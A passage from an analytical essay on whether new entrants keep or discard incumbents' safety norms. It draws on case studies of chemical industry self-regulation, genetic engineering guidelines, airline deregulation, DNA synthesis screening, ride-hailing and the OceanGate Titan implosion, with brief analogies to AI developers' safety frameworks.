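The precaution costs 2 million and prevents 5 million of expected harm, so society should want both firms to take it. Under liability alone, it pays for itself only if a firm has assets of at least 400 million, so only the richer firm has a financial reason to take it. The poorer firm can also undercut the richer one by skipping the precaution.

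Even the leading firm is judgment-proof if the disaster is big enough, because it can't lose more than its assets. If an accident would cause 100 billion of harm, cutting its probability from 1% to 0.5% is worth 500 million to society but saves a firm with 1 billion in assets only 5 million.

Insurance helps if the insurer checks precautions and charges careless firms more. But a firm with few assets has little reason to buy coverage for damages it would never have to pay, so a government may have to require insurance.

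Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found signs that businesses respond to these incentives in American industries with hazards that cause harm only after many years, such as workers' exposure to carcinogens. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large company can leave dangerous work to a small one, which will have little money to pay claims when they arrive. They counted firms, not accidents, so the study doesn't establish that the small firms took less care. The finding also suggests that some apparent newcomers in hazardous trades exist because incumbents prefer not to do the work themselves.

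### Responsible Care, a norm without penalties

The best-known test of whether an industry can hold itself to a norm comes from American chemical companies. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Except near a plant, people did not distinguish one company from another, so one firm's carelessness also hurt careful firms. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

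In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes required activities but did not specify what results firms had to achieve. A firm could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper or by phasing out a solvent. An AI developer that writes its own frontier safety framework has similar freedom.

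Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the findings. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

An early Australian study, Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), had already identified collective action problems in the programme, but the programme still spread. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries, including electricity, had based programmes on it. Judged only by the number of adoptions, it would have looked like a great success.

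King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), checked whether members of the programme polluted less. They used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the factories. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's emissions with those expected of a factory its size in the same branch of the industry.

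The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than comparable firms, and after 1990 they reduced their pollution no faster than non-members did.

In the simpler comparisons, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this method can detect an effect only from the fairly few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not make its members improve faster, and weaker evidence that it made them improve more slowly.

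The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside attention to the firms that had not joined. They also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, and so only appeared to pollute more. Emissions are also a poor guide to how well a firm would handle an emergency.

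An association of mostly large firms wrote the Responsible Care norm, yet firms that never signed it improved at least as fast, which complicates the view that incumbents are careful and outsiders careless. This doesn't contradict Shavell, whose argument applies best to rare disasters that could bankrupt a firm. Responsible Care's critics, by contrast, could track routine emissions in annual public reports.

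*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways in which self-regulation programmes go wrong. A firm with a poor record may join to hide it (adverse selection), a member may skip the required work (moral hazard), and firms may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). King and Lenox add that a trade association worried about reputation can try to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution. A fishermen's union that sets catch limits does not have this option, because its members suffer directly if the fish disappear.

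### Programmes with outside checks

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its own assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

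The nuclear industry also benefited from having few companies and from regulation that limited competition between them. An operator therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival that skipped precautions and charged less. Companies in an industry with active newcomers don't have that protection.

From this comparison, King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Outsiders are less likely than member firms to use penalties to harm a competitor, and competition law often limits what a trade association can do to its members. The outsiders could be a regulator, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners who publish each firm's record.

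King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives a similar account of the programmes that work. They rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and they evaluate compliance impartially, often through third parties. They also give members a forum to discuss and change the rules.

Responsible Care moved in this direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of the programme as saying it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King, citing a federal government report, says the research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise. But King's claim is a self-assessment, and stronger security checks are not evidence of lower emissions.

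### Conditions to look for

These studies suggest five conditions that an observer can check in any industry.

- **Visible breaches.** Outsiders need to see whether a firm is keeping to the norm. King and Lenox could run their test only because the law made factories report their releases. Useful signs are public data on results and inspectors whom the firm does not control. Without them, careful and careless firms look alike, and a newcomer can copy the paperwork alone.
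- **Liability that a firm can pay.** The observer should compare each firm's assets and insurance with the worst harm it could cause, and ask whether a court could trace the harm back to it. A gap between incumbents and entrants on this point gives the entrants a cost advantage. If nobody could pay, liability won't make even the incumbents careful enough.
- **Shared reputation.** Incumbents have the strongest reason to promote a norm when one firm's accident costs all of them customers or brings new rules. Responsible Care had this condition in full, and it was enough to start a programme but not to make members improve faster.
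- **Demanding customers.** An entrant has to match a precaution that buyers insist on, which is also what disruption theory would predict. Denicolò doubts that customers will pay more for a cleaner manufacturing process or for a cleaner ingredient that one company sells to another.
- **The threat of law.** A regulator needs both the power to punish and enough information to use it. The threat can make firms keep a norm before any law exists. It also raises the stakes of reaching the regulator first, because a rule based on Arco's gasoline or DuPont's substitutes leaves every later firm to meet a standard that suits the firm that got there early.

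## Newcomers that took over existing safety norms: genetic engineering, airlines and DNA synthesis

Six industries are useful for checking these conditions because each had a precaution in place before newcomers arrived, and there is a record of what the newcomers did with it. They mostly adopted the precaution in genetic engineering, airlines and DNA synthesis, and mostly set it aside in ride-hailing, deep-sea submersibles and self-driving cars.

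The six cases are a biased sample, because people remember them for something striking, such as a famous conference or a fatal accident. Industries where newcomers quietly copied the older firms' procedures, or skipped a precaution and got lucky, leave little to study. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to find a condition that explains it. The cases can therefore show how a condition worked, but not how often newcomers adopt norms. The airline studies are a partial exception, because they compare new carriers as a group, including the many that never had a fatal crash.

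### Genetic engineering after 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria altered this way could spread disease, and in 1974 researchers suspended certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, agreed on initial rules for most of the work, and put off some kinds of experiment.

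The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that set a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment meant measures such as sealed laboratories, and biological containment meant using organisms unlikely to survive outside them. A national committee of scientists and lay people oversaw the system with a local committee at each university.

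A university that broke the NIH guidelines risked losing its NIH funding, but this penalty didn't apply to companies without such funding. In March 1977 a federal committee recommended legislation to cover research that the NIH didn't fund. Congress considered extending the guidelines to private industry but never passed such a law, although some states and towns made their own rules.

Genentech, founded in 1976, was therefore largely free to ignore the guidelines, but it and many other companies sent details of their research to the NIH committee for approval. For example, Genentech and its partner Eli Lilly both asked for permission to exceed the guidelines' ten-litre limit on cultures. Genentech also made compliance easier by having the gene for human insulin built from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, since the guidelines treated synthetic genes more leniently. This was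 within the rules, but it spared the company the burden that university rivals faced.

The companies may have cooperated for several reasons. Their scientists came from universities, where the guidelines already governed daily work, so the professional pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described was strong. The companies also needed the government to approve their drugs later. The threat of legislation explains why a company would show its commercial plans to a government committee, which professional habit alone doesn't explain. Open defiance by one firm would have given Congress a reason to revive the bills.

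Of the four signs of an established norm, this norm showed adoption strongly and the other three more weakly. The NIH could punish universities but not companies, and it codified the rules only as a condition of its own grants. The norm's survival was not severely tested, because the NIH began loosening the rules in January 1979, before most companies had products to sell. University scientists and the NIH, which funded them, wrote the norm, not an incumbent firm, and the newcomers accepted it while the threat of legislation was recent.

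### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 the US government decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Deregulation ended those controls and let in many new carriers, but it left the safety rules in place. Critics feared that newcomers would spend less on maintenance and training to offer low fares, and that established airlines would have to do the same.

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler of the University of California, Berkeley, compared new airlines with large established ones for 1982 to 1985. The new airlines had a higher accident rate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. If anything, they seemed to spend more of their resources on maintenance than the established ones did. The Cato Institute cites these findings to argue for further deregulation.

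Barnett and Higgins (1989), however, estimated in *Airline Safety* that the newcomers' average risk of death per flight from 1979 to 1986 was twelve times that of the trunklines, the large airlines that predated deregulation. The difference was statistically significant. The trunklines' risk was about one in 11 million for 1977 to 1986, so the newcomers' risk was on the order of one in a million.

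The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different years and measure different things, and most accidents kill nobody. Barnett and Higgins also found that most of the 19 new jet carriers had perfect records, so a few crashes account for the whole excess. When a group makes few flights, a single crash can change its average a lot. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical newcomer's safety, although it mattered to passengers, who couldn't tell in advance which carriers would crash.

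The death risk of flying on the trunklines fell to about a quarter of what it had been in the early 1970s, which suggests that the newcomers didn't lower the incumbents' standards. Across all US domestic jet flights, the risk fell from one in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to one in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Barnett and Higgins think it would have fallen further without the inexperienced new carriers, but that isn't evidence that the incumbents relaxed their standards.

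It is hard to give a norm much of the credit, because a new airline has little choice about most precautions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify it before it can carry passengers, which includes approving its maintenance programme and training. The airline also needs insurance. After deregulation, failing carriers laid off experienced pilots and mechanics, who could bring their working habits to the newcomers. The maintenance figures are also ambiguous, because an airline with old aircraft or low wages would spend a larger share of its budget on maintenance without being more careful.

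A study would have to look at precautions beyond the legal minimum to isolate the norm, and accident rates can't separate those from precautions the law requires. Small commuter airlines became much safer after the government changed its rules for them in 1978, while they were also replacing piston-engined aircraft with turboprops. This suggests that the improvement came more from regulation and better equipment than from imitating the large carriers.

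ValuJet is a counterexample. It began flying in 1993 with low fares and second-hand aircraft, and it contracted out much of its maintenance. On 11 May 1996, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had shipped oxygen generators, which become very hot when activated, without the required safety caps. Federal investigators blamed the contractor for preparing the cargo badly and ValuJet for not supervising the contractor. They also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

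ValuJet had a certificate, so certification did not guarantee that the airline checked work done by another company. Later in 1996, congressional auditors found that new airlines tended to have more accidents, incidents and enforcement actions in their early years than established ones. This fits the idea that new airlines comply on paper before they become competent.

ValuJet had to stop flying for more than three months because of the breach, and it gave up its name after a merger in 1997. The FAA then required detectors and fire suppression in such cargo holds throughout the industry. Established airlines had been flying with the same unprotected holds, so a newcomer's crash raised the standard for them too.

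Airlines show all four signs, but mostly because the law required them to be certified and the regulator could ground them. ValuJet's crash showed that the regulator was not watching one part of the business closely enough.

### The contest over DNA screening, 2009

Gene synthesis companies had no such regulator. They make DNA to order. A customer enters a genetic sequence on a website, pays by credit card and receives the DNA by mail. Nearly all of it goes to legitimate research, but some could help a terrorist make a dangerous virus or toxin. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is.

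Blue Heron Biotechnology, an American supplier of synthetic DNA, was among the first to screen orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested software that flagged suspicious orders. A human expert then reviewed each flagged order and checked that the customer had a legitimate use for the DNA. By the mid-2000s, many suppliers screened orders in some way, although a few resisted, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

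DNA synthesis companies had reason to expect regulation. In 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and worded the law so broadly that suppliers feared breaking it by accident. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a short piece of smallpox DNA to show how little control there was. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says that companies took up screening partly to make sure that any government requirements would be sensible.

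Five German firms formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct that kept human experts in the review of orders. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of California, proposed a cheaper method. Software would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would keep up to date, and no expert would review the result. The saving mattered commercially because DNA prices were falling fast while experts' time was not getting cheaper.

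Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at Berkeley, called the dispute "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" in a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He argued that one company with a lower standard could lead the others to lower theirs. He was not neutral, since he had helped to write the IASB code. His prediction was reasonable but wrong, at least about the written standards. By September the two companies had withdrawn their plan, and in November they joined three others in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review.

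| | IASB code | Automated plan | IGSC protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Five German firms, then others such as Generay of Shanghai | GeneArt and DNA2.0 | GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies |
| Who judges a match | Human expert | Software alone | Human expert |
| How firms wrote it | Open workshops | Two firms' proposal | Closed meetings of large suppliers |
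| Outcome | Final in November 2009, later faded | Withdrawn by September 2009 | Launched in November 2009, became the main industry standard |

Pressure from customers is one explanation for the retreat. Maurer argues in *The New Self-Governance* that most successful industry self-governance relies on large buyers' economic leverage over their suppliers, and he includes artificial DNA among six examples. Progress Educational Trust's *First synthetic biology code of conduct launched* reports that the drug company AstraZeneca supported the IASB code. The IASB planned to certify suppliers every year and considered sending them fake orders, because it expected large drug companies to want more than a promise.

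The evidence that customers defeated the automated plan is weaker. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the plan met resistance because it was inferior to the screening firms already did, and doesn't describe any buyer threatening to leave. Existing practice probably mattered a good deal. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that GeneArt and Blue Heron both said their screening was already close to the IASB code. Adopting the cheaper plan would have visibly weakened their screening while the US government was preparing its own guidance and its officials were attending the industry's meetings.

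The largest suppliers proposed the weaker standard, and smaller firms defended the stricter one. The large firms then adopted nearly all of the stricter standard's substance under a protocol they controlled. The IGSC's founders had about 80% of world capacity, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, so their version was likely to prevail. They controlled the process because of their size, but they could not lower the standard as far as two of them had wanted.

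The government's guidance could also have weakened the norm. The draft recommended flagging an order only if its closest match was a pathogen or toxin on official control lists, which was less thorough than either industry code. A participant at a January 2010 workshop warned that firms which favoured cheap screening would embrace the official method and that others would follow to stay competitive. The final guidance kept the method. But Epstein and colleagues report that when the IGSC updated its protocol in 2017, it still required human review of ambiguous matches and went beyond the official lists. The low official minimum did not weaken the industry's written norm, even though that norm was voluntary and firms could have cited the guidance to justify doing less.

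### What the screening norm was worth by 2026

Newcomers kept joining the IGSC. It grew from five members to 33 in 2023, and 19 of the 33 had joined since the start of 2020, according to *A review of how nucleic acid or DNA synthesis is currently regulated*, a summary of a law dissertation. They included makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) reports that by 2026 the IGSC had 36 members with about 80% of the global market. Only companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote, so a small newcomer has to accept a standard that its larger rivals write.

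The 80% figure is somewhat doubtful. The dissertation found no source for it and noted that it had not changed since 2009, although the industry had changed enormously. The figure also covers only gene-length DNA, not the larger market for shorter pieces.

Membership is also an uncertain sign of careful screening. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a firm must show that it can screen before it joins, but the consortium doesn't require another test afterwards. The IGSC also doesn't monitor or enforce compliance, according to the dissertation. In this respect, the IGSC resembles Responsible Care in its first decade.

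In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus and the toxin ricin, with the knowledge of law enforcement. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped risky pieces, and only one of those asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. The researchers later sent openly suspicious orders to eight American firms outside the IGSC. All eight shipped, although law enforcement was supposed to have contacted them by then.

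The test couldn't distinguish a supplier that missed the danger from one that noticed it and shipped anyway, so these results don't show that 36 suppliers had failed to screen. Several IGSC members told the researchers that they had detected the sequences. They filled the orders because each piece was legal to sell and harmless by itself. Some added that they couldn't ask customers for authorisation without losing them to less careful competitors.

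So sequence screening, which is inexpensive, survived, but customer checks, which annoyed buyers, often didn't. Comparing a sequence with a database costs the supplier some money but hardly affects the buyer. Asking a scientist to prove that an order is legitimate delays the experiment, and the scientist can buy elsewhere. This also qualifies Maurer's argument about customers, because a large drug company may insist that its suppliers have a respectable screening policy, while individual researchers favor the supplier that asks the fewest questions.

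Legal pressure produced a different response in France. After the French government drew attention in 2024 to its controls on certain DNA fragments, more suppliers that served French researchers adopted screening tools. Edison and colleagues say these suppliers had previously turned down even free tools that protected customers' privacy. They don't give figures, and they favour regulation, but the comparison is useful because suppliers could already get the tools before the prospect of criminal liability changed.

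The United States moved more slowly towards mandatory screening. In April 2024 the White House made buying from suppliers that screen their orders a condition of federal life-science funding. In May 2025 a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

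NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's requirements. Researchers with federal money must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test suppliers and their screening software instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

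This supplies much of what the voluntary system lacked, namely visible breaches and a penalty large enough to matter. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the institute would get the money to do so much work so quickly (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers or benchtop machines that laboratories already own.

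Many suppliers want Congress to go further. The head of one writes in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, "Companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them. Synthetic DNA providers do." AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains that a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen, with audits and test orders to check compliance. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

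These suppliers already pay for screening and some competitors don't, so they would benefit from raising their rivals' costs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the policy's risks. Free screening software weakens the suspicion of capture, because a newcomer can avoid much of the technical expense. But checking customers still takes staff and costs a small firm more per order. The test orders are better evidence for the rule than the suppliers' support is, because they show that careful firms were shipping material they would have preferred to question.

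Judged by the four signs, DNA screening was widely adopted but only partly withstood its costs. Before 2026, the penalties often fell on firms that screened carefully, because asking customers questions could lose them business. Codification was under way but incomplete. Buyers' expectations and the threat of regulation seem to have kept the human expert in the written standard in 2009. Enforceable law looks like what could make suppliers act on the expert's findings.

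That law's reach is still uncertain. Monrad and colleagues at the funder Sentinel Bio (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A target of 80% of companies is stricter than one of 80% of the market, because a few large firms can't meet it by themselves. Chinese suppliers, which Edison and colleagues did not test, have an estimated 40% of world sales. Hopkins expects that access to American customers could persuade many foreign suppliers to screen, but a supplier with no American customers would have little to lose by refusing.

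## Newcomers that set existing safety norms aside: ride-hailing, deep-sea submersibles and self-driving cars

Comparing a DNA order with a database costs a supplier little, so newcomers could adopt the practice and still compete. The first ride-hailing companies, by contrast, offered cheap rides partly because they left out precautions that taxi companies paid for.

### Lyft, Sidecar and Uber, 2012 to 2013

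Most American cities required taxis to have a special licence and strictly limited how many they issued. Taxi companies also paid for commercial insurance, and many cities checked drivers before letting them work. Uber, which launched in San Francisco in 2010, let customers summon a car with a phone app. It was a new entrant compared with the taxi companies, but it worked mostly with drivers who already had commercial licences and insurance. Uber was itself the incumbent compared with Lyft and Sidecar, two younger companies that in 2012 began letting ordinary people carry passengers in their own cars.

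Uber (2013) gave its side of what followed in a policy paper that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, posted in April of that year:

1. Uber's partners had to buy commercial insurance and spend thousands of dollars on licences. Drivers for Lyft and Sidecar did neither, so their rides were far cheaper.
2. Lyft and Sidecar were betting that Uber would be too wary to copy them, and that regulators would not act before the new services had a critical mass of customers.
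3. Uber stayed out for over a year, because it feared that drivers would face fines or criminal charges.
4. Regulators in Austin and Philadelphia enforced the old rules aggressively. Those in New York, Seattle, Chicago, Boston and California did not.
5. Uber then announced that it would follow. If a competitor had operated in a city for 30 days without direct enforcement against its drivers, Uber would treat that as "tacit approval" and launch the same service. If regulators clearly and consistently enforced the rules within the 30 days, it would stay out.

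Under this policy, Uber's practice in each city depended on whether regulators penalized its least cautious rival for the same practice. A regulator's silence is weak evidence of approval, and Uber itself suggested that some regulators might be watching how the service developed while they worked out new rules.

In the paper, Uber also promised at least $1 million of insurance per incident and background checks stricter than any local regulator's. It said it could have tried to "use regulation to thwart our competitors", a way of raising rivals' costs, but preferred to compete.

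Uber had reasons to present itself as a reluctant follower. It was already using unlicensed drivers in California, and said the state regulator had given it written permission. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) reports that Uber had also ignored an early order to stop operating in San Francisco. Even so, Lyft and Sidecar moved first, and Uber gave up a precaution to match them. Sidecar helped to set the industry's norm but closed at the end of 2015.

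### Why regulators gave way

Edelman and Geradin (2016), in *Spontaneous Deregulation*, describe what happened to the rules. In "spontaneous private deregulation", companies ignore laws that appear to forbid their business, and the laws lose their force without anyone repealing them. They think an industry is most vulnerable when three things are true of it:

- **Its rules protect customers more than customers need.** People will accept an unlicensed driver more readily than an unlicensed heart surgeon, because the risk seems modest and they think they can spot bad service.
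- **Software can replace its expertise.** London's taxi drivers used to need intensive training to learn the city's streets, and now anyone with a map app can find the way.
- **Its rules protect third parties.** A fire in a rented flat can hurt the neighbours, but they have no say when a guest picks the cheaper, uninspected flat.

The last condition fits what disruption theory implied about safety, namely that precautions erode fastest when the people at risk aren't the customers.

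Platforms usually defend themselves by offering a substitute, such as letting passengers rate their drivers. Ratings probably encourage politeness and clean cars, but they are much less useful for preventing crashes, because nearly every trip with a slightly more dangerous driver ends safely and earns a good rating. Edelman advised companies that compete with the big platforms, but the article is fairly sympathetic to Uber and expresses doubt that taxi licensing was more reliable.

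Barry and Pollman call a company's strategy "regulatory entrepreneurship" when changing the law is an important part of its business plan. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. Then it gets its customers to lobby for it. When New York's mayor proposed to limit Uber's growth in 2015, users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, hundreds of customers wrote to the official responsible. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department not to interfere with its drivers.

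Barry and Pollman find that this works best against state and local rules, because a firm can choose where to fight and doesn't have to win everywhere. The music-sharing service Napster was also popular, but that didn't help it in federal court, where it faced a national copyright law.

So the threat of law, which kept genetic engineers and DNA suppliers cautious, weakens with time. If a regulator waits for evidence of harm, a newcomer may already have several hundred thousand satisfied customers when that evidence appears.

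### What replaced the taxi rules

California wrote the first statewide rules for ride-hailing companies in September 2013. The rules required driver background checks, vehicle inspections and $1 million of insurance during trips, but set no limit on the number of cars. The state had in effect legalised the newcomers' model, and it now required precautions much like the ones Uber had promised.

Those precautions had a gap, because the promised policy covered only trips that customers had requested. On 31 December 2013 an Uber driver who was waiting for his next request hit and killed Sofia Liu, a six-year-old pedestrian, in San Francisco. Uber said its insurance didn't apply because the driver wasn't on a trip. In 2014 California passed a law requiring insurance cover whenever a driver has the app on.

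Elsewhere, the companies resisted stricter rules. Barry and Pollman report that Uber often pushed for less insurance and less rigorous background checks than regulators wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper. Austin required fingerprint checks, and Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning to repeal the requirement, but voters kept it in May 2016. Both companies left the city and returned a year later, when the Texas legislature replaced local rules with a state law that didn't require fingerprints.

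Incumbent taxi companies launched their own apps, and some Florida counties put taxis and ride-hailing under a single set of rules. Judging by where each side started and where the industry ended up, the entrants mostly set this norm, though regulators restored part of what the entrants had left out.

Whether passengers and bystanders became less safe is still unclear. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi estimated that traffic deaths rose by about 3% in American cities after ride-hailing arrived, while Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis estimated that Uber reduced them by about 4%, mainly by giving drunk people another way home. Neither result is strong evidence about licensing, because both depend on how many people drive and in what condition. Uber reported 3,045 sexual assaults in the United States in 2018, over about 1.3 billion trips. Taxi companies published no comparable count,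 so we can't tell from this figure whether the old checks worked better.

### The case against the old taxi rules

Uber's defenders argue that taxi rules protected taxi owners more than passengers. The evidence is strong for one of those rules, the cap on licences. New York had about 12,000 taxi licences in the 1940s and about 13,000 some 75 years later, and Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years. A cap raises fares and the value of existing licences without making any single ride safer, and Edelman and Geradin think the resulting shortage also gave owners little reason to improve their service. Many bad rules have ended because people broke them. British law once required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag, and a few drivers risked heavy fines by ignoring this law before Parliament loosened the rules in 1896.

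The defence fails for the rules on insurance and driver checks, which protect people even if they also protect incumbents. It also leaves out passengers such as wheelchair users, because Uber and Lyft didn't have to guarantee accessible cars as most taxi fleets did. The newcomers rejected all the taxi rules at once, but California's 2013 rules show that a regulator could drop the cap on the number of cars and keep much of the protection.

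Popularity is a poor guide to which rules in a bundle should be dropped. Barry and Pollman accept that public support for a change in the law usually suggests the change is a good one, except where the harm falls on outsiders or where customers lack the information to judge what they are giving up. Both exceptions apply to many safety rules.

### OceanGate and the loss of the Titan

Operators of deep-sea submersibles traditionally have their craft approved by a classification society, a private body that sets engineering standards, reviews the design and inspects the vessel. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the industry's established protocols had contributed to a strong safety record. OceanGate, an American company that sold places on deep dives, abandoned those protocols in stages.

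OceanGate's first submersible, Antipodes, had a classification society's approval. But the Coast Guard certifies passenger submersibles only down to 150 feet, roughly the depth that rescue divers can reach, and OceanGate wanted to go much deeper, so it had Antipodes designated as a research vessel. This largely exempted the submersible from inspection. OceanGate called its paying passengers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists". When the Coast Guard's Miami office would let it carry only oceanography students, OceanGate went back to San Francisco, where it had previously obtained a designation.

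The company did not seek any Coast Guard approval for the Titan, which it built to visit the wreck of the Titanic. It asked about registering the vessel in the Bahamas but never replied after learning in 2019 that registration would require classification. The Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, whereas deep-diving submersibles typically have spherical hulls made of steel or titanium, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*.

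OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, claimed that classification societies impeded innovation. He tried to replace the norm of classification with sensors that measured strain in the hull and detected the sound of cracking. The sensors had some value. In 2019 their data helped persuade the engineering director that the first hull was unsafe, and he refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition. An inspection found a large crack, and Rush fired the director.

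OceanGate built a second hull for the Titan. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as the submersible surfaced, and the strain readings shifted afterwards, but nobody at the company analysed them properly. Rush left the engineering director's post vacant for the 2023 season. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded at a depth of 3,346 metres, killing Rush and the four others on board.

The U.S. Coast Guard blames the Titan's implosion on inadequate design and testing, and on OceanGate's failure to work out how many dives the hull could survive. The second hull made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried passengers towards a wreck at 3,840 metres. The company kept using the hull after incidents that damaged it. It also left the vessel outdoors for most of a Canadian winter and did not buy a cover quoted at $1,750. Staff who raised concerns risked being fired.

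The sensors had recorded the damage, but no independent person had the power to stop the dives. OceanGate's engineer lost his job after he withheld his approval, whereas a classification society can refuse approval and stay in business.

### Why peer pressure had no force

At a Marine Technology Society meeting in 2017, several others in the industry doubted that the carbon-fibre hull could withstand deep dives. They drafted a letter to Rush warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page lists the letter under the date 27 March 2018.

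The society never formally sent the letter, because its board thought doing so fell outside the by-laws. Rush saw a draft anyway, phoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee and said he was leaving the association. The chairman replied that he couldn't leave, because he had never paid to join. The remark was an appeal to Rush's sense of duty, but it also shows how little the committee could do to him. It couldn't even threaten to expel him, as the American chemical industry's association could with its members.

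OceanGate's partners had more leverage, and Boeing and a University of Washington laboratory used it by ending their work with the company. OceanGate had already used their names to gain credibility, and it carried on without them. Passengers could apply little pressure because OceanGate misled them about the hull's record, counting 49 dives by the scrapped first hull as the Titan's experience.

The authorities had warnings as well. A dismissed OceanGate director filed a whistleblower complaint in 2018, but the US workplace safety agency didn't investigate it in time, which the Coast Guard considers a missed opportunity. American law required the Titan to have a certificate to carry even one paying passenger. But the Coast Guard's guidance on submersibles dated from 1993, its inspectors lacked expertise, and the international guidelines were voluntary. The US National Transportation Safety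 Board, quoted by The Maritime Executive, concluded that the existing rules and voluntary guidance had "enabled" OceanGate to operate unsafely.

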